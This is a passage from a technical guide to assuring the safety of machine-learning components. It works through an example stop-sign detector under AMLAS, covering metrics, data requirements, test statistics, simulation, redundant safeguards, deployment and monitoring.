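The even chance is only an illustration, but errors do tend to persist. An advertising board that resembles a stop sign will probably still do so a tenth of a second later. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes detections at nearby times as "highly correlated" and models the chance of detecting an object as depending on whether it was detectable a moment earlier. In one example, a detector loses a car for three frames. Software that treats the misses as independent would lower its estimate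 of the probability that the car exists to 0.11, while software that allows for persistent misses would estimate 0.875. Assuming independence can therefore also make a system discard a real vehicle.

For SR2, a limit on false braking events per hour would be closer to the hazard than a limit on false frames. The team could measure how long false detections last on real drives and use this to decide how many false frames to allow.

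### Stage 2 and mean average precision

In stage 2, the team translates the component's requirements into limits on the model, including at least one for performance and one for robustness. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a common score for object detectors that combines several simpler measures.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the detector's box matches the true box around an object. It is the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes in the same place score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0. If both boxes are 40 pixels square and one is 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 1,200 pixels and cover 2,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.6. Testers count a detection as correct if it has the right label and its IoU reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5.

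Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. The detector gives each report a confidence score, and if engineers accept reports with lower scores, recall rises but precision usually falls. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall from 0 to 1, counting precision as zero at any level the detector never reaches. Mean average precision averages this figure over all types of object, and some tests also average over several IoU thresholds.

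Paterson and colleagues' requirement MLR1 is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Since this covers only one type of object, the mean can only be over IoU thresholds, if anything. MLR1 does not specify a threshold, although a score of 0.90 is much easier to achieve at a threshold of 0.5 than at 0.9.

Their robustness requirement, MLR2, is that the model must still meet MLR1 over the following conditions.

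| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

These conditions form 1,728 combinations, though some may never occur. A detector could score 0.90 on average over all of them and still fail in thick fog, so the team must specify whether the limit applies to each condition, each combination or only the whole set. It must also define terms such as "high" rain and justify its choice of conditions. The list omits snow, for example, which is reasonable only if the car will not drive in it.

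### Why a score of 0.90 is not enough

A detector can meet MLR1 and break any of the three component requirements.

Suppose a detector finds 90% of signs, never finds the rest and reports no false ones. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and zero after that, so its average precision is 0.90. It passes MLR1 but fails SR1, which requires 95%.

**False signs.** Precision depends on the share of reports that are false, whereas SR2 limits the share of frames that contain a false report. Suppose a detector is tested on 10,000 frames, half of which contain a sign. It finds 4,750 of the 5,000 signs and reports 200 false ones, each in a different frame. If the false reports are spread evenly across the confidence scores, average precision is about 0.91. But 2% of the frames contain a false sign, twice what SR2 allows.

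IoU measures how well boxes overlap in an image, whereas SR3 concerns position on the road, in metres. Suppose the car estimates distance from the apparent size of a sign, and the detector draws a box 10% too wide and 10% too tall around a sign 80 metres away. The IoU is 0.83, well above the usual threshold, but the car places the sign about 7 metres too close. A car that measured distance with another sensor might not make this mistake, so the limit on IoU depends on the rest of the system.

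Average precision is also calculated across all confidence thresholds, but a car uses the single threshold its engineers chose. SR1 and SR2 apply at that threshold.

Paterson and colleagues recognise that the team must justify the 0.90 threshold. For SR3, they propose calculating distances from the development images and showing that an IoU which violates the precision requirement also violates the distance requirement. But to rely on MLR1, the team must show the converse, that every unacceptable position error would make the detector fail MLR1. Otherwise the detector could pass with signs in the wrong place.

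The problem extends beyond stop signs. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out that common overlap and distance measures treat many kinds of error alike, even if some are far more dangerous. A detector that misses a distant parked car can receive the same score as one that misses a child in the road. *EPSM* (2025) proposes a measure that includes the potential risk of each object error, and reports that it identified dangerous errors that ordinary scores did not. The safety-based score in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) takes detection time into account, but the paper warns that the score cannot guarantee the safety of the whole system because it evaluates only object perception.

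The simplest solution is to keep SR1, SR2 and SR3 as separate tests, run at the confidence setting the car will use. Mean average precision is still useful for comparing models during development.

### Writing requirements that people can trace

Hawkins, who led the original AMLAS guidance, acknowledges in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) that AMLAS does not explain in detail how to write ML safety requirements. A later paper, *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), tries to fill this gap using the example of a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane.

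The study starts by requiring that the whole system's chance of leaving the safe area be below one in 100 million per hour. From this, the researchers derive a limit on perception, which must not misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. They then set separate limits on the model's accuracy, recall, precision and position error, with recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995. Because the limits are separate, a safety engineer can see which one deals with missed lane markings and which deals with false ones. This is difficult with a single combined score.

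Two steps in the study would need more support in a real safety case. The researchers calculate that accuracy must be at least 0.973 to control persistent errors, but choose 0.889 because of other safeguards in the design and test results. The lower threshold allows about four times as many errors, so the safety case would have to show how much the safeguards contribute. The researchers also limit the mean squared position error to 0.66 metres, but squared errors are in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which exceeds the original limit.

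Their template for requirements is still useful. It includes the operating conditions, the measure, the acceptable value, the number of frames, the permitted probability of failure and the required confidence. A team might use it to rewrite SR2 as "In daylight on urban roads in the UK, the detector shall report a false stop sign in three or more consecutive frames less than once per 1,000 hours of driving, with 95% confidence." The figures are only examples, but a tester would know what to measure.

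Shahbeigi and colleagues also define performance limits for particular sets of conditions, such as sun or rain, and add more sets until they cover the whole operating context. This is clearer than a separate robustness requirement like MLR2, because good results in sun cannot offset bad results in rain.

The team must validate the ML requirements before developers rely on them. AMLAS suggests that experts review the requirements, or that engineers simulate a system that meets them and check whether it behaves safely. For the stop-sign detector, the simulation should include a detector that only just meets each limit and produces realistic runs of consecutive errors. If the simulated errors are independent, the simulation will not expose requirements that wrongly assume independence.

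### Splitting the top-level claim

In the AMLAS argument patterns, the safety case separates whether the requirements are right from whether the model meets them. For the stop-sign detector, the claims would look like this.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| G1.1: The detector satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment | G2.1, and an argument about deployment from stage 6 |
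| G2.1: The development of the model satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3 | G2.2 and G2.3 |
| G2.2: The model satisfies the ML safety requirements | G2.4 and G2.5 |
| G2.3: MLR1 and MLR2 are a valid translation of SR1, SR2 and SR3 | Results of expert review or simulation |
| G2.4: The model satisfies the performance requirement, MLR1 | Verification results |
| G2.5: The model satisfies the robustness requirement, MLR2 | Verification results under the listed conditions |

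A score of 0.93 on the verification data would support G2.4 but not G2.3. The examples of detectors that pass MLR1 but fail a component requirement are all objections to G2.3, and testing on more images would not resolve them.

A good way to check how a claim has been split into smaller ones is to assume that all the smaller claims are true and look for a way the larger one could still be false. Suppose the claim that a car stops at every stop sign on its route is supported only by the claim that its sign detector meets its requirements. The car's object database has limited space, so it might discard a sign that the detector found. The argument therefore also needs a claim about the database, and probably one about the brakes.

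A requirement with a word such as "only" often contains a second claim that is easy to miss. Borg and colleagues split their initial requirement, that the system brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, into one requirement for missed pedestrians and another for unnecessary braking. The two failures need different limits because the driver can usually brake if the system misses someone but has almost no chance of counteracting sudden braking.

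Some requirements cannot apply to the model alone. For instance, the time needed to process a frame also depends on the car's computer. AMLAS requires the team to explain which requirements it has not fully translated, and engineers must address these when they test the integrated system.

### Recording assumptions

Developing the requirements usually reveals undocumented assumptions. Under AMLAS, the team must add them to the environment description or turn them into further safety requirements. A safety requirement is better when the system can enforce the assumption.

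For example, the 80-metre distance in SR1 is sufficient only if the car is slow enough to stop within it. With a one-second reaction time and comfortable braking at 3 m/s², a car can stop within 80 metres from about 69 km/h, but it needs about 147 metres from 97 km/h (60 mph). The team could limit the car's speed or require the detector to find signs from farther away. A note in an appendix that the requirement "assumes moderate speeds" would not prevent the car from being used on a faster road.

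A log for the stop-sign detector might include these entries.

| Assumption | What depends on it | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| The car approaches signs at no more than 69 km/h | The 80-metre distance | Enforce the speed limit in software |
| The camera supplies 10 frames a second | The number of false frames per hour and the time needed to confirm a sign | Treat a lower frame rate as a fault |
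| False detections last no longer than in the test drives | The number of false braking events | Measure them again for each new model |
| The camera is correctly aligned | The 1.2-metre position limit | Check alignment before each journey |
| The car meets about 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles | The acceptable miss rate for each sign | Compare the figure with maps of the actual routes |

It also helps to record whether an assumption makes the system look safer or less safe than it is. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that everyone within a metre of a crossing intends to cross, which is cautious but may cause unnecessary stops. They also assume that pedestrians cross only at the crossing, which removes a serious hazard from the analysis. Pai assumes that nothing in view could be mistaken for a no-entry sign, and admits that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic.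 A reviewer should check the optimistic assumptions first.

### Properties that resist a number

Explainability is harder to turn into a requirement. Borg and colleagues define interpretability as how much sense a model makes to a human observer, and explainability as how far the model actively provides details or reasons that make its workings clear. Neither property has a natural unit of measurement, and the right amount depends on who needs to understand the model.

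Under AMLAS, interpretability can count as an ML safety requirement only if the team can link it to a safety outcome. The team can start by asking who will use an explanation and what they will do with it. A passenger in a self-driving car doesn't have time to study an explanation before the car brakes for a stop sign. After a near miss, however, an investigator may need to know whether the detector missed the sign or the decision component ignored it. The requirement could be that the car stores the last 30 seconds of frames, detections, confidence scores and braking decisions, which a tester can check without measuring explainability.

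Clinicians can reject a cancer-screening tool's output. If the safety argument relies on them noticing the tool's mistakes, the team can give them a set of cases that includes known errors and compare how many of the errors they catch with and without the tool's explanations. The test should also include correct outputs, because explanations that make clinicians reject everything would not help patients.

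Sometimes the only available evidence is expert judgement, for example on whether an explanation makes medical sense. The team should then choose the reviewers and write down their criteria before seeing the results, and record any disagreements. If nobody can identify a safety outcome that depends on the explanation, the property may still matter to customers, but it does not belong among the safety requirements.

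## Gathering evidence from data and tests

In stages 3 to 5 of AMLAS, the team assembles data, trains a model and tests it on images its developers have never seen. The safety case makes claims about signs and weather that are not in any of the images, so a good test score is not enough to establish them. How far the evidence supports those claims depends on what the images represent and how many there are.

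### Four properties of the data

The team begins stage 3 by writing requirements for the data. Paterson and colleagues group these requirements under four properties and give sample answers that a safety case for the stop-sign detector might contain.

| Property | Meaning | Requirement | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data represent the system and the setting where people will use it | DR1: images are representative of those from the car's camera. DR2: all road signs in the images are ones found on UK roads | A different camera took the images, but its resolution is identical and its performance comparable. The images come from Germany, so the team must find and remove those with signs that do not apply in the UK |
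| Accuracy | Errors from collection, processing and labelling stay within acceptable limits | DR3: each box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it | The team trained the labellers and checked a random sample of boxes |
| Balance | Each class of object has enough samples | DR4: every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples | The team merged some rare wildlife warning signs into one class and used fewer of the many speed-limit signs |
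| Completeness | The data cover the conditions in the robustness requirement, for every class | DR5: samples exist for each viable combination of the listed conditions | There were too few images with heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones |

The safety case must claim that data meeting these requirements can produce a safe model and that the team's data meet them. A reviewer could object to several of the answers.

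Removing foreign signs deals with DR2, but Germans drive on the right, so most of their signs stand on the opposite side of the road from British ones. A detector trained on these images might do worse on signs at the left of the frame. The team would have to test for this before claiming that the images satisfy DR1.

Adding synthetic rain to images makes the data more complete but possibly less relevant. A model can learn to cope with an artificial effect and still fail in real rain, so the team should compare the model's results on real and synthetic images.

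Labelling errors distort the tests as well as the training. Suppose a van hides half of a stop sign and the labeller draws a box around only the visible half. A detector that correctly boxes the whole sign would then score an IoU of 0.5 and might fail the test.

Merging the wildlife signs does not satisfy DR4 as written. The merge is reasonable if the car responds to all the signs in the same way, but the team should change the requirement and explain why.

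### 1,728 combinations

The six conditions in the robustness requirement can be combined in 1,728 ways (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3). One image of each combination would satisfy the wording of DR5 but would provide little evidence of how reliable the detector is in any of them. To show with 95% confidence that the detector finds at least 95% of signs in one combination, testers need 59 different signs with no misses. Doing this for every combination takes about 102,000 signs. If the team adds snow, with four levels, the total rises to about 408,000.

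The word "viable" in DR5 allows the team to leave out combinations that cannot occur, but it should record the reason for each omission. Testers can also cover every pair of conditions with a few dozen images, but they might then miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. Paterson and colleagues give an example of a hard case with three conditions, a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

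The team can therefore judge completeness only against a list of conditions. It can show that its images cover those conditions, but however many images it collects, it cannot show that the list includes everything the car will meet.

### Three datasets

Developers train models on the development data and compare candidates on the internal test data. They cannot access the verification data until they consider one model ready for release.

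In stage 4, the developers record their decisions in a log. In Paterson and colleagues' example, they choose YOLO, a widely used type of object detector, and start from a network that already works in a self-driving truck, which saves training time. They have to explain in the log why what the network learned in a truck should carry over to a car. The developers train many candidates, discard those that break the safety requirements, and choose the one with the best compromise between missed signs and false detections.

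Choosing the candidate that scores best on internal tests makes its results look better than they should. Suppose 20 candidates each find exactly 90% of signs in the long run, and the developers test each on 1,000 signs. If the candidates' errors are unrelated, the best one will score about 92% on average by chance, although it is no better than the others. The effect is smaller when candidates make similar errors, but developers still need new data to measure how much of the best candidate's lead is real.

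Verification data can lose their independence even when a team follows the rules. Consecutive frames from one drive look almost the same, so if a team divides its frames at random, near-copies of the training images end up in the verification set. Dividing the data by place or journey is safer. If developers also study the failures from a verification and retrain the model to correct them, those images become development data, and the next model needs new images for verification.

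### Hard cases and representative cases

Paterson and colleagues recommend collecting verification data with "an adversarial mindset" and including more of the difficult but realistic cases than the car would normally meet. The data need not be balanced or complete. For the stop-sign detector, this means adding images at the extremes of each condition, and combinations that trouble human drivers or have caused problems for earlier systems. A random sample of ordinary driving would contain few of these cases, and the detector could fail on all of them without much effect on its score.

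However, the failure rate on such a set differs from the failure rate on the road. Suppose half of the verification images are hard, and the detector misses 10% of the signs in these and 1% in the rest. Its miss rate in the test is 5.5%. If only 2% of signs on real roads are that hard to see, its miss rate there is about 1.2%.

To make this correction, the team must report results for each kind of situation separately and know how common each one is. *CUBICS* (2026) takes this approach to safety-relevant ML components, estimating a separate failure probability for each situation. The estimate can become inaccurate if the conditions change. A car that moves from Arizona to Scotland will drive through more fog, and its overall failure rate will rise even if the rate in each situation stays the same.

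### What a proof of robustness covers

An HD video frame contains over six million numbers, and testers can try only a tiny share of the ways they might vary. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover a whole range of variations at once. The property usually proved is local robustness, which means that the model gives the same answer for every image that differs from a given image *x* by no more than a chosen amount, ε.

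Small changes to individual pixels have little to do with road safety, so researchers have developed versions of this property that describe real conditions. Paterson and colleagues suggest using a tool called DeepCert, where ε is the amount of fog. DeepCert can prove that no level of fog below ε makes the model misclassify any of the images in the verification set. They illustrate how a team might present such a result with a graph in which mean average precision drops below the required 0.90 once ε passes 0.5. The graph is not an experimental finding about a real detector.

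A proof of this kind leaves several things open:

- It applies to the images that the team checked, and a different stop sign may be less robust.
- A model can be robustly wrong, for example by missing a sign in clear air and in every level of fog.
- The "fog" is a mathematical model, which may not look like real fog to a camera.
- An ε of 0.5 has no meaning for a driver until someone relates it to visibility in metres.

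The methods also require a lot of computation, and Paterson and colleagues say they cannot yet handle the large networks in many industrial products. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes "severe scalability and specification challenges" in applying formal verification directly to foundation models, the very large models that developers adapt to many tasks. The paper favors proving properties of the smaller parts and interfaces around the model. It adds that a proven property of a model is useful only if someone connects it to a requirement of the system.

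A proof can therefore support the robustness claim for the stop-sign detector, but the team still has to estimate how often the detector fails on real roads.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers want this chance to be no more than 5%, they need

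*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), which is about 3/*p* when *p* is small.

If a system completes about 3/*p* trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below *p*. For a rate of one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials. The same rule also applies to smaller tasks, such as checking labels. If a random sample of 300 labels contains no mistakes, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the labels are wrong.

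Here, "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of *p* or worse would complete the test without a failure at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular system has a failure rate below *p*. That probability also depends on what people knew about the system before the test.

The trials must be independent and representative. At 10 frames a second, the stop-sign camera records 3,000 frames in five minutes, but those frames might show only a few signs. A better trial is one complete approach to a sign. In the earlier example, the car was allowed to miss at most one sign in 20,000, so the team needs 60,000 approaches without a miss. At 200 signs per 1,000 miles, that requires 300,000 miles of driving.

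If failures occur, the testers need more trials to support the same claim.

| Failures in the test | Trials needed for 95% confidence | For a rate of one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*p* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*p* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*p* | 6,300 |

The team should choose a row before it starts testing. If it extends the test after each failure until the results meet the requirement, it gives a bad system extra chances to pass. A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials, a tenth of the allowed rate, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials.

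### Ninety-five of 100, or 950 of 1,000

When failures are fairly common, testers usually want to estimate the failure rate rather than show that it is very low. Suppose two cancer-detection tools each find 95% of cancers, the first in a test with 100 cancers and the second in a test with 1,000. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98% for the first tool and from about 93% to 96% for the second, so the first might miss as many as one cancer in nine. Neither test shows that the tool finds at least 95% of cancers, because both intervals extend below that figure.

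Only patients with cancer count towards these totals. If one person in 100 has the disease, the testers must examine about 10,000 people to find 100 cases, and about 100,000 to find 1,000. If it affects one in 500, they need five times as many. They need still more if they want a separate result for each age group or type of scanner.

Testers can save time by adding known cases from hospital records, but this changes the proportion of positive results that are correct. If a tool detects 95% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of healthy people, 95% of its positive results are correct when half the people tested have cancer. In a population where one person in 100 has it, only 16% are correct. The same problem affects the design of clinical trials.

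### The case against relying on tests

To show a failure rate of one in a billion hours with 95% confidence, the 3/*p* rule requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby's figure of 115,000 years was for even odds.

Requirements as strict as one catastrophic failure per billion hours have a practical basis. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this rate gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a much weaker requirement for each would be hard to defend.

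*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

They also examined reliability growth models, which use past failures and repairs to predict how reliable a program will become. Using data from an earlier experiment with six programs, they assumed that removing bugs would keep improving each program at the same pace. Finding the last bug alone before a program met the target would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

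Later bugs take longer to find because the common ones appear first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault. This is a particular concern with machine learning because retraining a model to fix one mistake can change its behaviour everywhere.

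A good record with earlier products gives only limited confidence in the next one. If a company's method has produced a sufficiently reliable system *n* times out of *n*, and an assessor had no prior opinion of the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, this is about 92%, even on the generous assumption that the new project is just like the old ones.

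### Miles driven by self-driving cars

The best-known version of this argument for cars is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. It starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, they would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

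Waymo has now almost reached the first figure. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that the company's robotaxis have driven 271 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

This is strong evidence about injuries, which are common enough to count, but much weaker evidence about deaths. At the average US rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just support the claim that the robotaxis are no worse. A single death would raise the distance needed to support that claim to about 435 million miles. The software has also changed over time, so the early miles are weaker evidence about the current version.

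Ordinary crashes are even easier to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate implies about 64 crashes. By Kalra and Paddock's method, that gives an uncertainty of about 25% either way, far too little to explain the difference between the two rates.

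Driving can therefore answer some questions that seemed impractical to answer in 2016, but Waymo gathered most of this evidence while carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock asked what a company can show before it puts cars on the road, and a new company without Waymo's fleet would still have to drive as many miles as they calculated.

### Using evidence from before the test

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how engineers built it, what reviewers found and how similar systems performed. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge, called the prior, with the test results. But an assessor can seldom justify a complete prior, and one chosen for convenience could determine the conclusion.

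Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the part of the prior that the assessor can defend, and assumes the worst about the rest. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give formulas for classifiers such as a monitor that decides whether a car must brake. With no failures in *n* trials, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is no higher than *b* is at least

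*a*(1 − *t*)ⁿ / [*a*(1 − *t*)ⁿ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

Here *t* is a stricter target that the developers aimed for, and *a* is the assessor's confidence, before the test, that they met it. The formula assumes that if they missed it, the true rate is just above *b*, where a bad system has the best chance of passing.

For example, suppose the claim is a failure rate of one in 1,000, and the developers aimed for one in 10,000. The number of trials needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on *a*.

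| Confidence before the test | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 3,270 |
| 90% | About 830 |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence gains nothing over the 3/*p* rule, while one who starts with 95% needs no test because the development evidence already provides the required confidence. Reviewers should therefore examine the source of *a* at least as closely as the test report.

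Even with this method, testing cannot practically demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours. An assessor who is 90% sure that the system can never fail would still need about 85,000 years of testing to reach 95% confidence in that rate. Bloomfield and Rushby instead make predictions for one short period at a time. A new aircraft system might run for only 100,000 hours in its first year, with few copies in use. Given strong confidence in the design, about 10,000 hours of failure-free testing can support a prediction of no failures in that year, and ten copies could complete the testing in six weeks. The first year's experience then supports a prediction for the second, when more copies are flying.

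Philip Koopman, who writes on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to this approach when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby say he accepts it when there is justified confidence in the design. They agree that early users face a higher estimated failure rate than later ones, but consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start. The prediction also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which may not hold after a software update or in a new city.

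Strong prior confidence in a large neural network is hard to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves think that nobody can currently understand these networks well enough to rule out faults. Salako and Muhammad cite studies in which even the best pedestrian detectors kept making errors. In one of their examples, the assessor is 90% confident of a failure rate near one in ten billion. This figure is only an illustration, and a team would struggle to support anything like it for a perception model. The method suits conventional software better, including the simple safeguards around a learned component.

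Salako and Muhammad's main finding is that confidence in a system may never recover after a failure if the log records the failure's type. Suppose a monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger, and the assessor has set a minimum for its total failure rate but not for each type. The monitor then brakes once unnecessarily. The assessor's stated beliefs allow that a good monitor might never do this, so in the worst case the failure proves that the monitor is bad, and no amount of later success can restore confidence. If the log records only "one failure", the calculation allows confidence to recover, so the less detailed record gives the more optimistic answer.

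Teams should log each type of failure separately. They also need a way to decide which interventions were mistakes. If a monitor brakes the car and no crash follows, observers cannot tell whether the braking prevented one, so someone has to simulate what the car would have done without the intervention.

### Testing in simulation

Simulation makes very large numbers of tests practical. A thousand computers, each running 100 times faster than real time, could complete three billion hours of testing in about three and a half years. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their earlier paper and agree that faster computers have made far more testing possible. But they say the doubt then shifts to whether the simulated environment is right, and whether the program that marks each test as a pass or a failure can be trusted. For example, a simulator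 without translucent plastic bags cannot show how a car reacts to one, however long it runs.

Testers can also save time by concentrating on dangerous situations. In importance sampling, they make rare events more common in the simulator, then correct the result for how rare those events are in reality. Suppose the stop-sign detector can fail only when a sign is partly hidden in fog at dusk, which happens on one approach in 10,000. To show that it misses fewer than one sign in a million overall, testers need to show that it misses fewer than one in 100 of these partly hidden signs. That takes 300 simulated approaches instead of three million.

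The saving depends on the testers knowing how often such conditions occur and on the detector failing only in those conditions. If the conditions occur on one approach in 1,000, the true limit is ten times worse than the testers think. If the detector also fails in some other situation, the 300 tests will not reveal it. Salako and Muhammad cite calls for firmer statistical rules on when scenario testing can stop, how much risk remains and how well a simulator must match reality.

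The stop-sign team can check its simulator by reproducing a sample of real drives in it and comparing the detector's mistakes. If the detector misses different signs in the simulator than it did in the real drives, even a long run of simulated successes is weak evidence of how it will perform on the road.

### Independent safeguards

The third response is to require less reliability from any single component. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 trials, and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million trials. Testers could then check each channel with 3,000 trials instead of testing the pair with three million.

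Butler and Finelli consider the assumption of independence the weak point. Confirming it at very low failure rates requires the huge tests it was meant to avoid. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments with separately written programs, using several versions improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

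Suppose one sign in 100 is in thick fog, and two detectors each miss 10% of those signs and none of the others. Each detector then misses one sign in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates would give one sign in a million missed by both. But even if their errors in fog are independent, both miss one sign in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed a design that avoids having to measure this dependence. It pairs a complex, very reliable channel with one simple enough that engineers can hope to show it has no faults. The chance that both fail is then no more than the first channel's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the second contains a fault. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes this calculation as "pure arithmetic". If the main channel fails once in 1,000 demands and engineers are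 99% sure that the simple one is perfect, the pair should fail no more than once in 100,000, provided their doubts about the two channels are unrelated. Burns and Littlewood extend the design to real-time systems in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*.

This works well for the insulin pump, where a few lines of ordinary code can enforce a maximum dose. Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for vehicles and drones that use foundation models. A monitor checks the learned controller, and a simpler, verified controller takes over if the monitor detects danger. The monitor may be the weakest part. If it uses a neural network to recognise danger, the team needs evidence about that network too.

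When a safeguard has to perceive the world, it helps to choose one that fails under different conditions from the main system. Fog that impairs one camera would also impair a second, but it would not affect a map of known stop signs. The map would, however, miss a temporary sign at roadworks. The team should still test the camera and map together, especially on new roads in bad weather, where both are likely to fail.

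## Deploying, monitoring and updating the system

A model that passes its verification tests still has to run on the product's hardware, with live inputs and real users. In stage 6 of AMLAS, the team checks that the component meets its safety requirements under those conditions and plans how to detect if it later stops meeting them. The team repeats this stage for every update.

### Stage 6 and the stop-sign detector

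Paterson and colleagues divide the stage into four activities:

1. **Log the deployment assumptions.** These cover the hardware, sensors and software libraries, the inputs the model is likely to meet, and how the system will recognise that it has left its safe scope.
2. **Check the platform.** The team compares the real hardware and software with the log and shows that any difference is harmless.
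3. **Test the integration.** The test plan includes the expected results and the reasons why the tests are sufficient.
4. **Complete the argument.** The last argument pattern needs evidence from the first three activities, plus a process for dealing with broken assumptions for as long as the system is in use.

In the stop-sign example, the car's computer is identical to the one in the log, but the developers trained the detector with TensorFlow and the car needs TensorFlow Lite, a version of the library for small devices. The conversion quantises the model's weights, which means storing them at lower precision.

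If the weights range from −1 to 1 and each is stored in 8 bits, for example, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, and a weight of 0.123 becomes 0.126. Each change is tiny, but the detector combines many weights, so a sign that it used to report with a confidence of 0.51 might now score 0.49 and fall below a threshold of 0.5. The stage 5 results therefore come from a slightly different model from the one in the car, and the team must rerun the verification on the car's hardware to show that the detector still meets SR1, SR2 and SR3.

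The team can do most of this in a laboratory by replaying its verification images through the car's computer. It should compare the two versions sign by sign as well as in total, because the misses could now be concentrated on a few signs even if the overall miss rate is unchanged.

Replayed images do not test the camera or its connection to the computer, so the team also needs live tests, which should include a check of the frame rate. At five frames a second instead of ten, confirming a sign over three frames takes 0.6 seconds instead of 0.3. A car travelling at 69 km/h covers another 6 metres in that extra time, and the 80-metre detection distance has no margin for the extra distance.

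### Run-time monitoring and periodic review

Run-time monitoring, which Paterson and colleagues call online monitoring, checks whether the component is meeting its requirements while people use the system. A car cannot directly count the road signs it misses, because it would have to detect them to count them. It can detect other problems, such as blurred images, a low frame rate or disagreement with a map. The system needs a safe response to each of these, such as slowing down or switching to another component.

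Periodic review, or offline monitoring, checks whether the requirements still fit. The stop-sign team assumed about 200 signs per 1,000 miles when it set its limit of one missed sign every 100,000 miles. If the company expands into a city with ten times as many signs, the car will miss one every 10,000 miles. The detector could still pass every run-time check, because its miss rate per sign has not changed.

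Both kinds of monitoring have to deal with drift, a change after deployment in the data a model receives, which can degrade its performance. A hospital might buy a new scanner or start seeing older patients, and the team could detect either change in the model's inputs. A change in medical guidelines is harder to detect from the inputs. If experts revise how they grade a tumour, a grade that was previously correct may now be wrong, even though the images look the same.

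Paterson and colleagues list monitoring among the open questions in AMLAS, so teams using the method must design much of their own monitoring.

### A prostate cancer tool in NHS hospitals

A review after deployment can also reveal hazards that nobody described precisely during development. Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, studied the Paige Prostate Suite as three NHS hospital trusts began using it. The tool labels biopsy slides as suspicious or clear. On suspicious slides, it also marks the spot most likely to contain cancer, maps suspicious tissue and suggests a Gleason score, which indicates how aggressive the cancer is. It already had UK regulatory approval.

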